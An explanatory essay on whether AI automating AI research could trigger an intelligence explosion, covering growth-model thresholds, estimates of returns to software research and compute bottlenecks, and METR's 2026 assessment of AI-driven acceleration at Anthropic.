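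The slides list several other omissions from the model, most of which would delay the singularity if included. The model leaves out construction times and the extra cost of expanding an industry very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a six-year path has time for only about three rounds of construction, each funded by growth from the last. The model also assumes that plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work, which rules out bottlenecks.

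However, the model may also understate acceleration, because it keeps the automation share fixed throughout a simulation, even as the AI workforce becomes enormously larger and its software more efficient. Better AI would probably take over more tasks. An economy that started below the 13 per cent threshold could then eventually cross it, and one that started above it would accelerate sooner than the simulation suggests. The model also leaves out learning by doing, the improvement that comes from producing more of something, which would add to the feedback.

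### What 13 per cent means

The 13 per cent threshold is an automation share, so surveys of how many people use AI at work can't show whether the economy has passed it. Suppose that all ten members of a design team use AI every day, and that it saves each of them an hour in a ten-hour day. A survey of users would give 100 per cent and a survey of time saved would give 10 per cent, but neither figure is the team's automation share.

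In the model, f is the percentage by which effective labour rises when the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent. To measure f for the design team, we would have to double the AI available and see how much more work the team finished with the same people. If f is 0.13, doubling the AI workforce raises the team's effective labour by about 9 per cent, and a hundredfold increase by about 80 per cent. A team that already has as much AI help as it can use would gain nothing from more, so its f would be close to zero however often its members used AI.

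Tasks also count according to their share of labour costs. Writing routine emails might be a large share of the tasks people use AI for, but it would add little to f if employers spent little on it. Where the automation happens matters as much as how much there is. AI that did 13 per cent of the work in offices and shops but none in chip research would leave the sum far below 1, since production would contribute only 0.13. A survey would need separate answers from chip designers, process engineers and AI researchers about which parts of their work would still go faster with more AI.

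## Could AI software research be enough by itself?

In the modern form of Good's claim, AI improves only its own software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and hold the stock of chips fixed to see whether software progress could keep accelerating by itself, although they don't expect companies to stop buying chips.

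Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train one in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. The first AI able to do all the research might need a lot of computing time. If it took thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would soon increase that number. They roughly estimate that the extra researchers might cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two.

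That would be a single jump in speed. They use a toy model to show when progress would keep accelerating. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how many papers the second doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if progress fizzles | Time taken | Papers needed if progress explodes | Time taken |
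|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

Research gets harder in both cases in the table. In the fizzle, where r is 0.63, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so a workforce that only doubles each time falls behind. In the explosion, where r is 1.71, each doubling takes one and a half times as many, so the workforce gets ahead and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. When r is exactly 1, the number of papers needed doubles each time.

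Progress could still be fast for a while if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the first five still bring a 32-fold gain in about ten months. Eth and Davidson think that gain may be similar to what leading AI systems now achieve in a year from software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3 instead, the doublings after the first take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on.

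### Is the return to software research above 1?

In the growth model with four activities, software research has a return, r, of about 1, right at the threshold for explosive growth on its own. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, for several kinds of software.

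| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within set limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, but its estimate could plausibly range from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

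They then adjust these figures. Improvements made after training, such as better scaffolds, multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Efficiency figures also miss much of the value of new abilities, which might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past progress happened while computing power was growing fast, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range is consistent with either progress that slows down or an intelligence explosion.

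Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. These estimates are very uncertain, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists Ho and Whitfill's range as 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision.

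*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that the data and assumptions behind all such estimates are less reliable than most people realise. One difficulty is deciding what counts as research effort. A company's headcount leaves out the universities and competitors whose published ideas it uses, as well as the computing power used in experiments. Tadepalli cites a calculation by Ho and Whitfill in which including this computing power raises the growth of research effort from a continuous rate of 85 per cent a year to about 115 per cent. That would lower an estimate of r based on staff alone by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9.

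### More researchers on the same chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a million AI researchers shared today's chips, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can replace scarce computing power. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits progress. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road.

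Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would explode on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can replace human researchers:

- **If σ is above 1,** r must be above 1, as in the simple software loop.
- **If σ is exactly 1,** r times labour's weight in research must be above 1. If labour has a weight of one-third, r must be above 3.
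- **If σ is below 1,** β must be below zero, so new ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

They think the last condition is fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

One study estimated σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to falling computing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In the basic model, σ is 2.58, so labour and computing power replace each other easily. An alternative model counts only experiments close in size to a company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper, and the estimate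 of σ falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and the companies did not publish how much computing power they used for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices in another way. At that value, labour and computing power are weak complements.

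An experiment could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would make progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips by finding bugs before running an experiment, choosing ideas more carefully and stopping a test as soon as the result was clear. They could also learn more from small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Work on prompts and scaffolds needs few large experiments.

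Their most important point is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company with the same amount of compute can run ten times as many experiments on models as capable as today's. But if it uses the gain to train a more capable model instead, a full-scale test still takes as much compute as before. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments continue to show what will work in the largest models.

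Even if computing power limits research, a large speedup may come first. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, fitting a year's progress into 12 days. The result is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, unlimited labour can at most double the speed when σ is 0.5, but can increase it 500-fold when σ is 0.9. A one-off 30-fold speedup could be enough for an intelligence explosion, even though it would not be a self-sustaining acceleration.

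### The time it takes to train a successor

Long training runs could also slow the loop, because researchers can't use a new model until it is trained. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Companies would have a strong reason to do this, since a model that took months to train might be out of date by the time it was ready. They could also improve existing models with fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training.

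Eth and Davidson suggest that progress could become extremely fast as long as each training run is somewhat shorter than the last. Progress could become infinite at a finite date only if the runs also shortened quickly enough for their total length to be finite, which is Ord's condition, but a very fast takeoff would not require this.

### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

Most estimates of r treat research effort as a single quantity, which assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this is odd, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

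Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, while efficiency is how much work a chip can do on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency if AI could already do it. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very cheaply, but the tasks left to people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the AI workforce is spread thin. An explosion therefore needs two returns to be above 1:

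efficiency return = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort

capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

Here σ measures how well more work on one research task can make up for less work on another. Tadepalli uses continuous yearly growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) and 0.86 for research staff (about 2.4-fold). The efficiency return is therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, only just above the threshold.

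Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the capability return using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If σ is 0.61 and software accounts for just under half of the growth in time horizons, the capability return is about 3.5.

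All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency has the lower return is more reliable, since it held in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

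The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The table shows the return each would give on its own.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly efficiency gain | Weight | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed science score, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.2 |
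| Computing power needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.1 |
| Gains in language models that work equally well at any size | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.1 |

The last row matters most for a research loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. It comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as models use more computing power. If AI researchers could find only changes like these, progress might slow once companies stopped adding chips.

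Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until a company has enough computing power to use it. Capabilities would then stop improving on a fixed stock of chips, however good the research was. But they also suggest a less worrying explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have focused on methods that suit large models because they knew computing power would keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

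Tadepalli's capability estimate is also less certain than a return of 3.5 suggests. The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the 49 per cent does not reflect the main dispute about chips. However, the model could underestimate an explosion, because it assumes that people always keep some of the tasks and treats AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions as only more efficient.

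### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Tadepalli asks whether past trends are fast enough to lead to an explosion, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared in early 2025.

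The threshold comes from following an improvement around the loop:

1. Research makes AI algorithms three times as efficient. Past data suggest that a threefold increase in research effort brings about a threefold gain in efficiency, so the return to research is 1.
2. The more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model. Across past models, a threefold increase in the computing power used for training has gone with a rise of about 7 points on the ECI, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a threefold gain in efficiency has the same effect.
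3. To sustain the pace, the new model must make research three times as productive. Spread over 7 points, this requires a continuous gain of about 15 per cent for each point.

The 9 per cent comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI made little difference to research productivity then and has since quadrupled it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, the 7 points in the example would make research only about 1.9 times as productive, so each pass through the loop would produce a smaller gain than the last.

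The fourfold gain is the least reliable input. It comes from Anthropic staff's estimates of how much their models help them, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only human work, but research needs chips too. If labour made up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise total effort by only about 3 per cent per point. For both reasons, the loop could be much weaker than the 9 per cent figure implies.

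The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of algorithmic progress, which would change the threshold a great deal if research effort still tripled.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% |
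| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Figure used in the calculation | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages, a higher estimate | 7% |

With the highest figure, even a 9 per cent gain would sustain an acceleration. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the companies knows how large that share was initially.

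The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would have been about 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so their calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average during this period, but not that it is still far from doing so. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work at the companies could narrow the range.

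### The case that an explosion is possible

Chan and colleagues take the same evidence as a reason for urgency. They accept that AI's contribution to research has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. Their paper appeared on 28 September 2026, and Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

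Chan and colleagues start with the size of the workforce. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow another 100-fold within months or years. The American research workforce took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues also expect AI to take over more and more of researchers' work, whereas chip design software mostly helped engineers do theirs.

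One argument that extra researchers would matter is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That may well be true, but it does not mean that ten times as many would bring a similarly large gain. If σ were 0.5 and labour and computing power started with equal weight, cutting the number of researchers to a tenth would reduce research output by more than 80 per cent, while increasing it tenfold would raise output by only about 80 per cent. The argument supports a large speedup only if extra researchers can make up for scarce chips.

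They then consider what could stop the loop. They think diminishing returns probably would not, mainly because of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, since it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, though, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results. AI research offers similar feedback when an agent can quickly test whether a change makes training more efficient. Their evidence on tasks that are hard to automate comes from a growth model rather than from measurements. They found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion.

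This is a good case that an explosion is possible, which is all that Chan and colleagues claim, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is. An r above 1 is necessary if ideas keep getting harder to find, but the loop could still fail for lack of computing power or data, or because only people can do a few of the tasks. Even if none of these obstacles would stop the loop alone, together they might slow it.

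### An acceleration that stays inside AI research

Even if the software loop accelerates, the economy might not. When Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow from broad capabilities in their model, only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. The loop can therefore become self-sustaining no matter how slowly the broad ones, which raise economic output, improve.

Suppose that efficiency doubles in two months, then in one and a half, then in just over one, as in the toy model's explosion. The first doubling raises broad capability by 10 per cent, the second by 5 per cent and the third by 2.5 per cent. The monthly improvement in broad capability therefore falls from 5 per cent to 3.3 per cent and then to 2.2 per cent. AI research accelerates, but AI's usefulness to everyone else grows more and more slowly.

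If a shortage of data held back other kinds of work, mathematics and software might advance very quickly while less self-contained fields changed little. This pattern is already partly visible. AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

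A loop that improves only some kinds of algorithm may also produce only a growth spurt, because the algorithms that AI can't improve become a bottleneck. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

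If only AI research sped up, there would be an intelligence explosion but no takeoff, since a takeoff must also transform the economy. The single-field account would be right about AI research, but wider change would still depend on progress in other fields. Skill at AI research may soon lead to broader abilities, however. Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover how to make models learn from far less data, or keep learning while people use them. Either discovery could remove the data shortage holding back the rest of the economy.

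## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Estimates of the software loop's present strength have mostly relied on what staff at AI companies say about their own productivity. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, was able to study Anthropic's internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

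METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. METR was not paid, although Anthropic gave it free use of its released models. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

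### How much faster the models are improving

METR measured progress by models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, to put unreleased and public models on the same timeline. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (old pace = 1) |
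|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these fit the data about equally well. The assumptions matter because a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of improvement. If many test tasks are similarly difficult, a small improvement could let a model pass many of them at once and raise its score sharply.

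METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Most of the METR team settled on a doubling, partly because of evidence that isn't public.

Anthropic had reached a similar figure. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same document Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR depended on Anthropic's data, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

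### What caused the acceleration

Models can improve faster because a company uses more chips to train them. METR checked Anthropic's records and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. That left AI assistance and other changes, such as hiring, as possible explanations. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

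The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

METR's check on training compute also leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for the tests. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

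speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples what researchers can do and the chips stay the same, software progress becomes 3^0.55 = 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples the computing power for experiments, progress becomes three times as fast. In this model, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that speedup and computing power for 45 per cent. Splitting METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute.

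Tadepalli assumes that the company can keep adding chips without the price per chip rising. If the price rises, the company will add fewer chips and AI will account for a larger share of the speedup. Dividing the speedup between AI and chips is also partly an accounting choice, since the extra chips would be less useful without AI to write the experiments. The division still matters for the single-field account, because a software loop has to work on a fixed stock of chips. In the example, such a loop would get a speedup of 1.8 instead of 3, and the rest would depend on money to buy or rent chips, which belongs to the economic loop.

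Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding has the most bearing on whether the acceleration will continue, but it is one of the hardest to check.

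### Why more code is not the same as faster research

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code.

Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. Suppose a project takes ten days, three spent writing code and seven spent choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI instantly writes 80 per cent of the code, the coding takes 0.6 days instead of three, and the whole project takes 7.6 days, making it only about 1.3 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes as long as writing it by hand would have, the project goes no faster at all. The share of code written by AI also can't rise above 100 per cent, so it will stop rising even if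 AI's contribution keeps growing.

Measuring the amount of code has a different problem, since the extra code may be less valuable. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. But Thomas Kwa of METR argues, in a piece listed in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher can do.

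The share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision would be a better sign of how close AI is to replacing researchers, but it doesn't measure speedup either. If an agent worked alone for a week on experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running, the share would rise, but the next model might not arrive any sooner.

In informal polls in October, where Anthropic employees voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

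In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold productivity gain as worth as much to the company as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. This speedup would apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as programming. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful yet.

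A large gain for researchers could still produce only a doubling in the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the necessary gain in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally provides half the progress and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
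2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must become four times as productive to double the speed and nine times to triple it.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain needed today is larger than it was at the start, perhaps tenfold.

The result is close to the 12-fold average in the staff polls, but both figures are so uncertain that their agreement is weak support. If Anthropic increased computing power for experiments in proportion to AI's help, as Tadepalli supposes, tripling labour would be enough to triple the speed in the second step.

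### One doubling or a loop that sustains itself

Cotra's third step also shows how to distinguish a one-off speedup from a self-sustaining one. Suppose that research effort normally triples every year and the return to research, r, is 1, so software efficiency triples too. AI then doubles the research the company can do. If AI never becomes more helpful than that, the faster progress soon makes new ideas harder to find, and the pace falls back towards normal.

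| Time since AI doubled research effort | Pace if its help stays twofold (normal pace = 1) | Help needed to keep the pace at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.5-fold |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 6-fold |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 18-fold |

Keeping the pace doubled would require AI's help to triple every year. If the pace were still doubled after a year, that would suggest AI's help had grown, unless something else, such as a new training method, was responsible. But it would not show that the loop could sustain itself, because much of the growth in research effort would still come from people and chips. METR's data cover only about a year since the change, which is long enough to estimate a new average pace but too short to tell whether the pace is rising.

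A better test would repeat the measurement every six months for at least two years. Each time, METR or another outside group would need figures for headcount, training compute and the computing power used for experiments. The results might follow one of these patterns, with the old pace as 1:

- A fall from 2 to 1.4 and then 1.2 would suggest a one-off gain.
- A steady 2 would suggest that growing help from AI, or some other change, was making up for harder ideas.
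- A rise from 2 to 3 and then 5, while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, would be strong evidence of an accelerating software loop.
- The same rise with much faster growth in computing power could mean that the economic loop was doing part of the work.

Even the third pattern would not prove that software could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, because the stock would still be growing. Proving that would require a version of the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, in which some teams got more AI help but no extra chips. The benchmarks would also have to get harder, because Anthropic's are increasingly saturated and a slower rise in scores might mean only that the models could already do most of the tasks.

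The people most alarmed by the assessment expect something like the third pattern. Cotra argues that better models will speed up researchers even more, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. The assessment persuaded some forecasters to move their forecasts earlier. Their case is strongest on the direction of change. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the estimate of a doubling surprised even people who follow the subject closely.

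Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic's progress just before late 2025 was relatively slow, so twice that pace may be less than twice its fastest sustained rate.

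The extrapolation to superintelligence is much less certain than the doubling. It requires the pace to keep rising, but the public data show only one change of pace. They also don't show that AI's help has passed the level needed for a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues put that level at 15 per cent per index point when the average gain was about 9.

### A step or a gradual rise

The acceleration seems to have included both a jump and a steeper trend. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could support the view that Anthropic's Mythos model brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Newer internal models continue the faster trend, which makes this view harder to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before,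 also fitted quite well. In that version, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time jump, and the lasting part is smaller than METR's main estimate.

The faster trend may also have an older cause. In 2024, AI companies began to release reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI reports that in its public data, these models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as other models', although several other curves fitted about equally well.

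The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and followed much the same pattern, with the pace of improvement suddenly doubling and then holding roughly steady. If reasoning training had doubled the industry's pace and coding agents had then doubled it again, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Anthropic may instead have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

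This is the best sceptical explanation of the public data. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and OpenAI's record suggests that a new training method can sustain a faster pace for some time without much research help from AI. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons are redacted, so the public evidence can't rule this explanation out.

Whichever explanation is right, reasoning training caused at least part of the speedup in model improvement. It was a breakthrough but not a recursive one, because people developed it before AI could do much of their research. The pace of improvement then appears to have settled at a higher level instead of continuing to climb, as we would expect after a large invention outside a self-improvement loop.

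AI's direct contribution seems to have grown more gradually. Anthropic reports that its engineers' code output was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when models could work alone for longer. METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life". If METR is right about AI's share of the speedup, AI can make a large difference to research well before it can replace researchers. That would be further evidence against Good's idea of a critical size, but it wouldn't rule out a sudden jump later, when AI takes over the last tasks that people do.

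### Results that nobody can mark automatically

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, but research also involves deciding which tasks are worth doing. METR extended its tests in this direction on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. The update includes tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original time-horizon tests, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

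Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because a computer can't check such work the way it can check mathematics or programming. It may take months to see whether a new research direction was a good choice.

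Data from inside other companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for real work by their own staff. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, so a 33-hour horizon on the benchmarks would correspond to one hour at OpenAI. Naam finds that the gap has been growing.

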